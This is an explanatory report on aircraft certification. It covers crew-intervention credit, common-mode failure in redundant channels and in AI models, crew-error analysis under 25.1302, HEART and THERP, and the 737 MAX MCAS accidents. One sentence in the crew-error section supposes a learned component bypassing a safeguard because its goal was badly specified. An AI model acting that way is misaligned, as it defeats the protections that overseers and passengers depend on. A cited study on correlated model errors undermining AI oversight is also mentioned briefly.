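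This credit applies only if the action does not take exceptional skill or strength, and the analyst must also consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all. Crew action may reduce the effects of a failure, but it may not replace appropriate design. The latest revision also calls for applicants to document pilot response times more clearly. This change follows instructions Congress gave in 2020 after two crashes involving MCAS, an automatic flight control function on the Boeing 737 MAX.

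Credit for crew intervention can greatly relax the requirements. If the landing system steers toward a taxiway and nobody intervenes, the result is catastrophic and the limit is 10⁻⁹. If the crew always notice and go around, the result is a sharp rise in workload, which is classed as major, and the limit is 10⁻⁵. Assuming that the crew recover therefore allows the malfunction to occur 10,000 times as often. It also lowers the assurance level from A to C and removes the requirement that no single failure can cause the malfunction.

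For the passengers to be as safe as before, the crew could miss no more than one such error in 10,000:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹

If crews missed one in 100, the aircraft would crash from this cause at a rate of 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the limit. An authority might well refuse to give so much credit for crew action, arguing that the crew was standing in for proper design. But it would have to rely on judgement, because the assessment contains no miss rate to check.

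With no crew aboard, the credit disappears. If the aircraft carries passengers, the misbehaviour is catastrophic again, so its limit is 10⁻⁹, level A applies and no single failure may cause it. The designer might add a monitor that breaks off a bad approach. If the monitor fails on only one demand in 10,000, and independently of the steering function, that function can misbehave at a rate of 10⁻⁵ and the combined rate still meets the limit. But the monitor needs a failure rate, an assurance level and evidence of independence, none of which was required of the pilot. A supervisor on the ground could take over instead, though only through a data link that can also fail.

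Removing the crew would also change how failures are classified by severity, because minor, major and hazardous conditions are defined partly by crew workload. Analysts would have to rank failures by safety margins and injuries alone. Failures that are major today because a pilot would recover could become catastrophic, which might raise the number of catastrophic conditions far above the hundred assumed in the Concorde arithmetic. Three hundred conditions could each meet the 10⁻⁹ limit and still add up to 3 × 10⁻⁷, three times the total the British officials had in mind.

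Nor can a learned system that replaces the pilot inherit the pilot's failure rate as its target, because the assessment never contained one.

### Redundant channels and shared causes

Engineers usually reach very low failure rates by duplicating equipment. Suppose the airliner has two vision channels, each of which reports a wrong runway position once in 10⁴ approaches, and it lands in the wrong place only when both are wrong in the same way. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both are wrong on the same approach is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁸, and the chance that they are wrong in the same way is no higher.

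Now let a tenth of each channel's failures come from causes that affect both:

- shared failures: 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵
- separate failures that coincide: (0.9 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁹
- total: about 10⁻⁵

The pair is a thousand times as likely to fail as it would be if the channels failed independently. Neither eliminating the separate failures nor adding a third channel exposed to the same causes would change the total much. For shared failures to contribute no more than 10⁻⁸, they could make up at most one in 10,000 of each channel's failures.

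Engineers know how to look for physical causes of this kind, such as a shared power supply, wires that run past the same hot pipe, or two channels placed where one burst tyre could destroy both. The FAA also expects a common mode analysis, which covers shared mistakes in specification, design and manufacture. For a learned component, the shared mistake is likely to be in the training.

If both channels run copies of one model, the copies make the same errors, so the shared fraction rises from a tenth to all of them, and the pair fails at 10⁻⁴, the same as a single channel. The second copy still helps if a processor fails. Separate cameras would give the copies slightly different images, but someone would have to measure how much that helps. Under the FAA's definition, an error made by both copies counts as a single failure, so it must not be able to cause a catastrophic condition on its own.

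A manufacturer might respond by ordering two different models from two teams. Software engineers had the same idea decades ago, and *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested it. Students at two universities, told not to discuss the project, wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and all 27 then ran on a million random cases.

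Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and a program from California failed on all of them too.

Around half the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. Their result came from one small application, and they concluded only that a system with multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation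 predicts, not that multiple versions are useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote in three languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. Many of the agents had written code that computed the circle passing through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Letting programs vote in threes still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419, which suggests that voting removed errors unique to one program and left the shared ones.

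*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve language models. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when one model had written all the programs.

These experiments tested ordinary code, which differs from a trained network even when an AI has written it. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, compared trained models. On a standard set of small photographs, two convolutional networks trained on the same images made strongly correlated errors. Their errors correlated only weakly with those of other kinds of model, so it helps to mix designs. But the models were small and deliberately unpolished, and they made errors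 far more often than any system an authority would approve.

Even a weak correlation is expensive at low failure rates. For two channels that each fail with probability p, and whose failures have a correlation of ρ:

chance that both fail = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 10⁻⁴ and ρ at 0.1, the result is again about 10⁻⁵. Li and colleagues follow the convention of calling a correlation strong above 0.7, but a correlation of 0.1 is enough to eliminate the thousandfold improvement.

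Better models may not fail more independently either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate language models agree more often when both are wrong. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that errors grow more similar as capability rises. Nobody has shown that runway detectors behave the same way, but the applicant has to demonstrate independence, and these results make it hard to assume.

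### Filling in the network's box

Much of the method works unchanged for a learned component. Landing on a taxiway is catastrophic whether a neural network or a broken gyroscope causes it, and the severity determines the allowed failure rate. The logic of the fault tree also holds, so the analyst can add the network as another box, but it is difficult to assign that box a failure probability.

For a mechanical part, the FAA asks for the steady failure rate in the period between early defects and wear-out, taken from service history where it exists. A neural network has no such period. A new network also has no service history, and retraining produces another new network. Engineers can estimate Pai's failure probability by testing, but no practical amount of testing will demonstrate a probability as low as 10⁻⁹.

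Pai's definition is also hard to reconcile with the circular. The definition averages over conditions, so a network that always fails in rare glare gets a low failure probability. The FAA usually wants the analyst to assume, with a probability of one, that the aircraft will meet any condition it was designed for. If the airliner is approved to land in glare, the network's failure probability in the tree would also be one. The FAA does publish lower probabilities for some conditions, such as one flight in a hundred for a crosswind above 20 knots, and applicants may propose others if they have the statistics. Its list covers wind, gusts and icing, but not glare, haze or worn paint. Nobody could collect statistics for many of the combinations of conditions that make a network fail, because nobody has identified those combinations yet.

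The other entry an applicant cannot look up is the fraction of failures that two models share. The experiments suggest that it is well above one in 10,000, but they don't provide a value for any particular pair.

Assurance levels don't fill the gap for hazardous or catastrophic failure conditions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have shown learned components to be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C, the level for major conditions, for selected uses such as classifying runway signs. Above level C, according to the paper, standard verification is not sufficient. Something else therefore has to keep the network's errors from becoming hazardous or catastrophic.

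Christensen and colleagues also describe a case that needs no failure rate. In their simplified collision avoidance system, a large table holds the correct advice for every point on a grid of situations. Engineers train a network to reproduce the table in less memory, run it at every point, and store the correct answer wherever it errs. This finds and corrects every error on the grid, but situations between the grid points need a separate argument. The same method can't be used for a network that interprets pictures of runways, because nobody has a table of correct answers for every possible picture.

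Where an applicant cannot validate an important number, the FAA wants extra conservatism in the analysis or the design. The most conservative failure probability for the runway network is one, which means the analyst assumes that it will point at the taxiway and the rest of the aircraft has to meet 10⁻⁹ without it. A manufacturer could do this analysis today, but a more reliable network would get no extra credit.

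## Analysing operator error before approval

Aircraft manufacturers already plan for pilot error without estimating how often it occurs. Under paragraph 25.1302, they accept that trained crews will sometimes press the wrong button, and they show that the design keeps such mistakes from causing disasters.

### What 25.1302 requires

The paragraph covers equipment that pilots use from their seats to fly the aircraft. Part (a) requires the controls and information the crew need for their tasks. Under part (b), these must be clear and within reach, and the crew must be able to see the effects of their actions where safety depends on it. Part (c) requires equipment to behave predictably and let the crew intervene. Part (d) requires that, as far as practicable, the equipment help the crew manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service.

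A working group recommended these requirements in 2004, and EASA adopted them in 2006. The FAA issued a final rule in 2013, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*. Cessna called the criteria "highly subjective" and expected officials to disagree about them. Garmin said that very few applicants had truly complied with the European version. The FAA replied that disagreements came from having no criteria.

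The FAA explained how to comply with section 25.1302 in advisory circular AC 25.1302-1. A design can help the crew notice and undo an error, or make its effects plain while leaving the aircraft able to land safely. It can also discourage the error with a switch guard or a confirmation step, or block its effects through system logic. The FAA warns against overusing these protections, because too many guards might keep the crew from shutting down an engine in time.

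Part (d) excludes clumsy handling of the flight controls, malice, recklessness and actions under duress. The FAA considers that other requirements cover handling skill and that designers cannot be expected to anticipate deliberate harm. Part (d) does cover deliberate acts in good faith, such as when a crew ignores a genuine alert because they take it for another false alarm. In that case, the design that produced the false alarms is at fault.

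The circular describes five kinds of evidence:

- a statement of similarity, which compares the design with one already approved
- a design description, such as drawings or an account of the cockpit's design philosophy
- a calculation or analysis, for example of whether pilots can see every instrument
- an evaluation, in which people try out a mock-up, simulator or aircraft that need not match the final design
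- a test, which uses equipment that does match the final design, with an FAA official present

The FAA expects more rigorous evidence for designs that are novel, complex or closely tied to other systems, and a learned function in the cockpit would probably be all three.

### From a task to a verdict

For years after the rule took effect, the industry had no guidance on how to analyse crew errors. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, noticed the gap while reviewing reports on the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Its working group, with members from Boeing, Embraer, Garmin and other companies, then wrote *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (GAMA Publication 22, 2024). GAMA offers the method as an optional resource.

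A human factors specialist leads the analysis, with help from pilots, system designers and safety engineers. The team first writes down its assumptions: the aircraft is in its normal state when the crew board, unless the analysis specifies otherwise, and the pilots are qualified, rested and trained on the equipment but will still make errors. GAMA recommends considering one error at a time.

The team then breaks the crew's work into tasks and sub-tasks as small as pressing a button or choosing between two routes. The breakdown must also include the moments when the crew could catch an earlier mistake.

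Next, the team checks each sub-task against a list of error types. GAMA's example is the Human Error Template, which has eleven, including failing to act, acting too early, turning a knob too far and using the wrong control. Not every type applies to every task. *Predicting pilot error on the flight deck* compared the template with three other methods on an approach and landing, and analysts using the template predicted errors most accurately.

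The analysis excludes many imaginable errors at this point because nobody would reasonably expect them in service. A pilot may well press a similar button next to the right one, but is unlikely to press a button when reaching for a knob, or to operate an unrelated switch on the overhead panel.

For each remaining error, the team describes what would happen if nothing in the design prevented it or helped the crew recover, and ranks the outcome using the severity classes for equipment failures. The team then lists the mitigations, checks that each would be available and work in time, and ranks the outcome again. If the mitigations lower an error from catastrophic to major, they need close scrutiny because the case for approval depends on them.

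An error in normal conditions is acceptable if its final severity is major or lower. If it is still hazardous or catastrophic after the team has considered every practicable mitigation, the applicant may argue that the error is no longer reasonably expected in service. Features that make an error less likely, such as a switch guard or a confirmation step, count toward acceptance only in this argument, because they do not lower the severity of an error that still occurs.

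GAMA supplies a blank worksheet with a row for each phase of flight. Here is one row for the invented airliner, whose pilots select the landing runway on a touchscreen. The row is shown vertically to fit the page.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Phase and conditions | Approach to an airport with parallel runways, low cloud, two pilots seated |
| Task and sub-task | Prepare to land: select the runway the controller assigned |
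| Error type | Wrong control used: pilot touches 27 Right, next to 27 Left on the list |
| Without mitigations | Aircraft lands on 27 Right and hits an aircraft waiting to depart. Catastrophic |
| Mitigations | Second pilot checks the choice before it takes effect; alert sounds if the choice differs from the flight plan; crew can reselect or go around |
| With mitigations | Alert sounds and the crew go around, with much more work to do. Major |
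| Acceptable? | Yes |

A careful reviewer would object that the alert can miss an error when the runway changes late in the approach. Suppose the flight plan lists 27 Right and the controller changes the runway to 27 Left. If the pilot then touches 27 Right out of habit, the choice matches the old plan and the alert does not trigger. Only the second pilot, who is also busy with the change, could catch the error. The team would have to add this case to the worksheet, and perhaps require the crew to update the plan before the system accepts a runway.

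### Why an error is not a failure condition

The worksheet looks much like a functional hazard assessment and uses severity classes that GAMA borrowed from it. But GAMA insists that a crew error is not a failure of the crew. A failure condition is acceptable if it is rare enough for its severity, whereas GAMA's method sets no allowed rate for crew errors.

Nobody can reliably predict how often crews will err, a problem that also affects the system safety assessment. The FAA therefore wants crew errors analysed separately from that assessment. An applicant may use numbers in the analysis, but has to show that the approach is valid.

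When the safety assessment relies on the crew to handle a failure, it assumes they are certain to succeed, while the error analysis assumes the same pilots are certain to make a mistake and examines the consequences. Using both is more cautious than using either alone, but neither estimates how often crews respond correctly.

GAMA treats crew errors made while responding to a failure separately. If an engine failure is already hazardous, its combined severity with a crew error is at least hazardous, so the major-or-lower rule would be impossible to meet. GAMA sets no acceptable severity for these errors and instead refers applicants to the part of 25.1309 that requires designs to minimise errors that could create further hazards.

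Simulator trials can't replace the worksheet, because rare errors seldom turn up in them. Suppose crews select the wrong runway once in 1,000 approaches, and a manufacturer has 20 crews fly five approaches each. The chance that nobody makes the error is:

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

In a fleet flying 2,000 approaches a day, the error would occur about twice a day, but it would not appear in nine out of ten such trials. The manufacturer could design a scenario to provoke the error, but GAMA points out that this may prime the pilots and change their behaviour. The FAA adds that a trial without errors may only show that the scenarios were too easy. Trials are more useful for checking the worksheet's assumptions, such as whether crews notice the alert.

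### Numerical estimates from the nuclear industry

Nuclear engineers use human reliability analysis to quantify operator error when they calculate the risk of a whole plant.

The oldest well-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain began developing in the 1960s. He and Henry Guttmann published the full handbook for nuclear control rooms in 1983. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes the method as combining a task analysis with error probabilities and performance-shaping factors, which are conditions such as stress or poor training that make errors more or less likely. *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) notes that analysts still use THERP's numbers, in many other industries and with newer technology.

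The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985, is quicker to use. The analyst matches the job to one of nine general task types, each with a base error rate. The analyst then picks from 38 error-producing conditions, each with a maximum multiplier, and judges how strongly each one applies on a scale from 0 to 1:

error probability = base rate × [(multiplier − 1) × strength + 1]

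Each further condition adds another bracket to the multiplication. Suppose an operator has to do a fairly simple task quickly or with scant attention, which has a base rate of 0.09. A shortage of time to detect and correct errors has a maximum multiplier of 11. If the analyst judges that it applies at half strength:

(11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6

0.09 × 6 = 0.54

The operator is expected to get the task wrong slightly more than half the time, but much of this estimate depends on the analyst's judgment. If the analyst rated time pressure at a strength of 0.2, the error probability would be 0.27, and at full strength it would be 0.99. The base rate already describes a hurried task, so adding time pressure may count the same haste twice. Adding distraction, which has a maximum multiplier of 4, at half strength would raise the original estimate to 1.35, and the analyst would have to cap it because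 a probability cannot exceed 1.

The evidence behind the multipliers is uneven. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, screened about 25,000 papers and other sources and found 180 with usable error data. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, sometimes only because they found no new evidence to challenge the original value. They raised the multiplier for inconsistent displays and procedures from 1.2 to 3. The multiplier for an unneeded extra team member rests on three studies, one of them about driving tests. Bell and Williams are more confident about which conditions matter and how these rank than about the size of each effect.

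Validation studies give moderate support to methods for predicting operator error. In the 1990s Barry Kirwan had 30 British practitioners use THERP, HEART or a third method to estimate error rates whose true values were known. About 72% of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true value, and no method was clearly better. A later international study compared predictions with the performance of real crews in simulated nuclear accidents. Bell and Williams cite it as evidence that HEART gives insights equivalent to those of more complicated methods.

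A plant manager can use an error rate estimated to within a factor of ten to decide which task to improve first. The same estimate is much less useful for approving an airliner, where one severity class allows a hundred times the failure rate of the next. If the estimate is one error in 1,000, the true rate could be anywhere from one in 100, which would make the reliance on the crew unsafe, to one in 10,000, which would make it acceptable. The FAA's caution about such numbers therefore seems reasonable.

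HEART's lowest base rate, 0.00002, does not apply to a crew watching the landing system, although it would easily meet the limit of one missed error in 10,000 worked out earlier. The rate is for a person responding to a system command with help from an automated system that interprets the situation accurately, but the airliner needs the crew to step in when the automation's interpretation is wrong.

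### The same row without a pilot

If a learned component listened to the controller and selected the runway, with no pilot on board, engineers would analyse it as equipment under 25.1309 rather than as crew under 25.1302. Rerunning the worksheet for this component still shows which parts of the method depend on the operator being human.

| Column | Entry for the learned component |
|---|---|
| Task and sub-task | Unchanged |
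| Error type | Selects 27 Right when the controller said 27 Left |
| Without mitigations | Unchanged: catastrophic |
| Mitigations | Separate logic rejects a runway that differs from the flight plan and orders a go-around |
| With mitigations | Go-around with significantly smaller safety margins. Major |
| Acceptable? | By GAMA's rule, yes. Under 25.1309, only if the condition is also rare enough |

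The task analysis still applies to an autonomous system because a person or a system still has to choose a runway. The severity rating also applies, since a collision is just as bad whoever made the choice. The mitigations apply in principle, but the team has to check each one again. The system has no second pilot to consult, and a second copy of the model would probably mishear the same words. The alert does nothing unless engineers connect it to something that responds. A block built into the system logic works as before.

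The pilot's error passed regardless of how often it happened, because its outcome was no worse than major. Under the rule for the component, the same outcome would have an allowed rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour and an assurance level of C.

Finding candidate errors is also harder. The template's error types still describe what can go wrong with an output, but the team can no longer judge which errors to expect. The FAA defines a reasonably expected error as one that has occurred with comparable equipment, or that general knowledge of human performance would predict. That knowledge lets a team dismiss the unrelated switch on the overhead panel, because a pilot would have to reach for it. A component that sends numbered commands has no switches to reach for, and it may be as likely to replace command 41 with command 14 as with command 42. The team might therefore have to keep errors that it would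 rule out for a person.

Some of the rule's exclusions would also have to be removed. The rule excludes errors in manual flying because pilot training and other requirements deal with them, but no flight examiner has checked the component. It also excludes malice and recklessness, but these are states of mind, so the team cannot use that exclusion when a component bypasses a safeguard because its goal was badly specified.

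HEART's numbers transfer least well to neural networks. Its base rates are for human error, and several of its conditions concern the human body, so they don't apply to a network. For example, Bell and Williams multiply the error rate by 1.2 for each 24 hours of lost sleep, and find that people are least reliable at around three in the morning.

Unfamiliarity with a task can make a person 17 times as likely to err, and models also do worse on unfamiliar inputs. HEART can use one multiplier for people because unfamiliarity affects most of them in broadly similar ways. Each model, however, would need its own multipliers, and retraining could change them.

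Engineers can put a model through the same approach 100,000 times and measure its error rate in each condition directly. Nobody can do that with a crew, which is partly why HEART relies on old experiments and expert judgment. Engineers could then fill in a table for the model with far better data than HEART's, though the table would cover only the conditions they thought to try.

### Attempts at an equivalent for AI

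No aviation authority yet accepts a table of base rates and multipliers for learned components. Skogstad and colleagues suggest that analysts could for now place AI under factors in existing methods, such as interface quality or operator training. They see this as a stopgap because nobody set the values in those methods with AI in mind. They would prefer new task types and context factors designed for AI if analysts keep using such methods. They also warn that any analysis of a system that keeps learning would soon be out of date.

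Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) propose a framework that applies failure rates, mean time between failures and human reliability analysis to AI systems. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) comes closer to replacing the base rate. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measures each separately. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time might always fail on the same tenth of its tasks, or fail unpredictably on any of them, and an analyst would want different mitigations in the two cases. These measures describe the agents tested and do not give analysts multipliers to apply to other agents.

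Other work concerns people who work alongside AI. *Performance Shaping Factors*, an online reference on human reliability, adds factors specific to AI to standard ones such as time, stress, complexity and training. One proposed factor of this kind is how well an operator's trust matches the system's actual reliability. This could help an analyst estimate whether a pilot will accept a wrong runway from the machine, but the analyst would still need another source for the machine's own error rate.

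*TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao and Tong, 2026) uses teams of language-model agents to simulate human crews. If this worked, analysts could run thousands of cheap trials and observe errors too rare to appear in trials with 20 real crews. But the agents would have to make the same mistakes as people, about as often and under the same conditions, and checking this for rare errors would require human data that analysts lack.

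## Testing whether a person will catch the machine's failure

When an applicant counts on pilots to correct a failure, the failure gets a milder severity class and the design includes less protection against it. On the Boeing 737 MAX, pilots did not respond as the manufacturer had assumed, and 346 people died in two crashes.

### MCAS and the "major" rating

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737. Early in the design, Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large. To improve the handling, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, so that they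 do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the original design of MCAS in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, and a high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

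Boeing ranked unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as major, a class that allows about one occurrence in 100,000 flight hours and does not forbid a single failure from causing it. The rating depended on assumptions about pilots, including these four:

- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
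- Pilots act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for example by retrimming.
- Trained crews follow the procedure they have memorised for the failure.

Boeing used the same assumptions for flight control hazards on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance.

Boeing also assumed a response time. FAA guidance tells test pilots who are evaluating a malfunction to delay their response, often by one second for recognition and three more for reaction. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that applicants seemed to have turned this delay into a design assumption that any pilot will respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the expected movement before a pilot stepped in was small:

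0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

The reviewers found no studies that supported the three-second figure. It dates from decades ago, when crews constantly watched their autopilots.

Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in an engineering simulator, where engineers moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and feel the column get heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate the pilots' response to the movement whatever its cause, so nobody simulated the false sensor reading that could set MCAS off. In the real aircraft, that reading would also activate the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and trigger alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. An airline crew would therefore have to interpret several symptoms at once, rather than the single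 one presented in the simulator.

### Three flights with a false reading

The first of the three flights took place in Indonesia in October 2018. The left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and the captain's stick shaker ran for the whole flight. After countering several automatic trim movements, the captain used the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim. He turned the trim back on, the problem returned, and he disconnected the trim again. The crew went through three checklists and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

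A different crew then flew the same aircraft, with the same fault, as Lion Air flight 610. The first officer asked a controller to confirm the aircraft's altitude, and later its speed. When the flaps came up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS acted again. MCAS stopped for almost two minutes when the crew extended the flaps, but after they retracted them, it acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but their last few corrections were not enough, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

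The FAA responded by ordering an expanded procedure for the failure. On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, its left sensor began to read 59 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds, and the captain only partly reversed this. After a second activation, the crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, they seem to have turned the electric trim back on and used it briefly. MCAS acted again five seconds later, and the nose dropped. All 157 people on board died.

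With the electric trim off, pilots have to turn the trim wheel by hand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the wheel takes more force to turn the faster the aircraft is flying and the further it is out of trim. The Boeing engineering simulator that the reviewers tried did not reproduce these forces, so a pilot could not have learned from it how hard the wheel would be to turn.

None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. Boeing had also reasoned that several false activations were no worse than one because the crew would retrim after each, which is almost exactly what the Lion Air pilots did for six minutes.

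### What the investigators found and recommended

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA:

- Require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX for all the alerts that could accompany an uncommanded control movement, and to improve the design, procedures or training where necessary.
- Require the same of manufacturers of all other US-certified airliners.
- Notify foreign authorities and encourage them to check their own processes.
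- Develop methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
- Revise FAA regulations and guidance to include those methods.
- Develop design standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots which indications matter most.
- Require airliners to have such tools.

The request for validation methods addressed a gap dating back to at least 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry found no method for evaluating how likely human error was with a particular design.

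The Joint Authorities Technical Review looked at how the assumptions had got through certification. Boeing did not identify MCAS as needing to comply with 25.1302, the rule on crew interfaces and errors, so nobody designed human factors tests for it. Boeing instructed its designers to remove a hazard or protect against it before relying on pilots, but it used pilot action as a primary mitigation for MCAS. Boeing also removed the description of MCAS from the draft crew manual, so the FAA board responsible for training requirements was not fully aware of the function.

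Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds, then extended it to low speeds during flight testing. Pilots tried the extended version in a simulator and did not change its severity classification. But the reviewers found no documented safety analysis of any software version after the high-speed one.

The reviewers also questioned a calculation for an MCAS failure that Boeing ranked as hazardous. To meet the limit of 10⁻⁷, the assessment multiplied the probability of the failure by 10⁻³, the chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ would have been enough. They thought the 10⁻³ figure was meant for choosing flight-test cases, not for this kind of calculation.

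One of their recommendations, which applies well beyond Boeing, was that the FAA examine every major hazard for which crew action is a key mitigation, to see whether it could be catastrophic.

### Building a better test

Congress responded in 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires a review of FAA guidance on human factors and pilot interfaces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. It also calls for regulations requiring applicants who change an approved airliner to assess each significant change using realistic pilot response times, and to update the assessment if the design changes again. Such a rule would have applied to the low-speed version of MCAS.

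Another provision, quoted in GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), bars the FAA from certifying a new or changed airliner unless the applicant has used realistic response times, supported by test data, analysis or another technical method. The ban starts only once the FAA has issued regulations following an expert review. In the same publication, GAMA called on industry to develop ways to validate assumptions about crews and demonstrate realistic response times. It recommended testing with all the effects of a failure present, including those from parts of the aircraft that have not changed. An advisory committee had also urged the use of multiple failure modes and expected crew skills, and the FAA (2022) replied that it would evaluate its regulations, policy and industry standards on how people and machines interact.

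For the hypothetical airliner that finds the runway with a camera, a test like Boeing's would push the aircraft off the centreline to check whether the pilots steer back. They probably would, because the display would show the deviation. But when the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway, the display shows no deviation. To test whether pilots catch that error, engineers would have to feed the false position into the whole simulated aircraft, so that the crew see both the misleading display and any remaining clues outside the window.

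The choice of pilots matters too, because a test pilot who knows which malfunction is coming will respond faster than an airline pilot on an ordinary flight. The 2020 act requires manufacturers to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience in operational evaluations. In December 2025, GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) gave more detailed advice for certification tests:

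- Use three to five crews, and more than three if the design is novel, complex or closely tied to other systems.
- Include pilots with close to the minimum hours for the aircraft and, where practical, some with more than 3,000.
- Leave out test pilots who helped develop the design or the test scenarios.
- Train the crews on the equipment without hinting at which failure they will face.

If the authority approves, GAMA also allows one pilot to be a confederate who knows the script, so that experimenters can create the right conditions for the other pilot.

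Five crews may be enough to expose a confusing display, but they say little about how often crews in general would miss a failure. Suppose the true miss rate were 45%. The chance that all five crews would still succeed is:

0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05

If crews catch the failure in all five trials, that result cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that they miss it almost half the time. For the landing system's assessment to hold, they could miss no more than one in 10,000.

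### How long pilots take

*Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), written for the FAA at the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, reviews the evidence on response times. It describes simulator studies from the early 1980s in which pilots took two or three seconds to detect an urgent message, five or six to decide what to do and one or two to start doing it. The total of eight to eleven seconds is at least twice the four that applicants had assumed.

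Pilots' response times can vary widely. In one study of collision warnings, pilots responded in under two seconds on average, but they had known about the other aircraft for 40 seconds from an earlier alert, and they received several warnings during the session. In another experiment, 16 pilots had to speed up while descending, and the automation unexpectedly levelled the aircraft to keep it from going too fast. Only seven worked out what was happening and slowed down, and they took 18 seconds on average. When the researchers added cues that showed the conflict between the pilots' inputs and the automation, all the pilots responded correctly.

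Cardosi and colleagues regard simulator performance as a best case and warn against applying results from one group of pilots to all pilots. They want the FAA to consider building a collection of pilot performance data, which could include anonymised safety reports.

MITRE, which runs a research centre for the FAA, has measured how pilots perform in real emergencies in its own research. McCollum reports in *First-Time Measures of Pilot Performance Have Potential to Transform Aviation Safety* that the team searched data from 30 million flights and found 16,000 records of stalls or aircraft coming too close together. The team timed each step of the recovery, compared it with the time available, and calculated how often crews would run out of time or make a mistake. The pilots did not know they were being studied, which removes a major weakness of simulator trials. But a new type of automation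 has no flight records, so the applicant would have to argue that its failures resemble the ones MITRE studied.

The crew may have very little time to respond to a warning. The ASHWG, an advisory group on avionics, cites the crash of Asiana flight 214, in which a low-speed warning came about 11 seconds before impact. The NTSB found that this was too late for the crew to correct the problem.

The invented airliner has the same difficulty. On approach it descends about 700 feet a minute, so at 100 feet it is between eight and nine seconds from touchdown. If the crew need eight to eleven seconds to begin responding to an alert, they may still be deciding what to do when the wheels touch the taxiway. An alert at 200 feet gives them about 17 seconds, but they would have to start a go-around sooner than that because the aircraft keeps sinking for a moment afterwards.

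### Why better automation gets worse supervision

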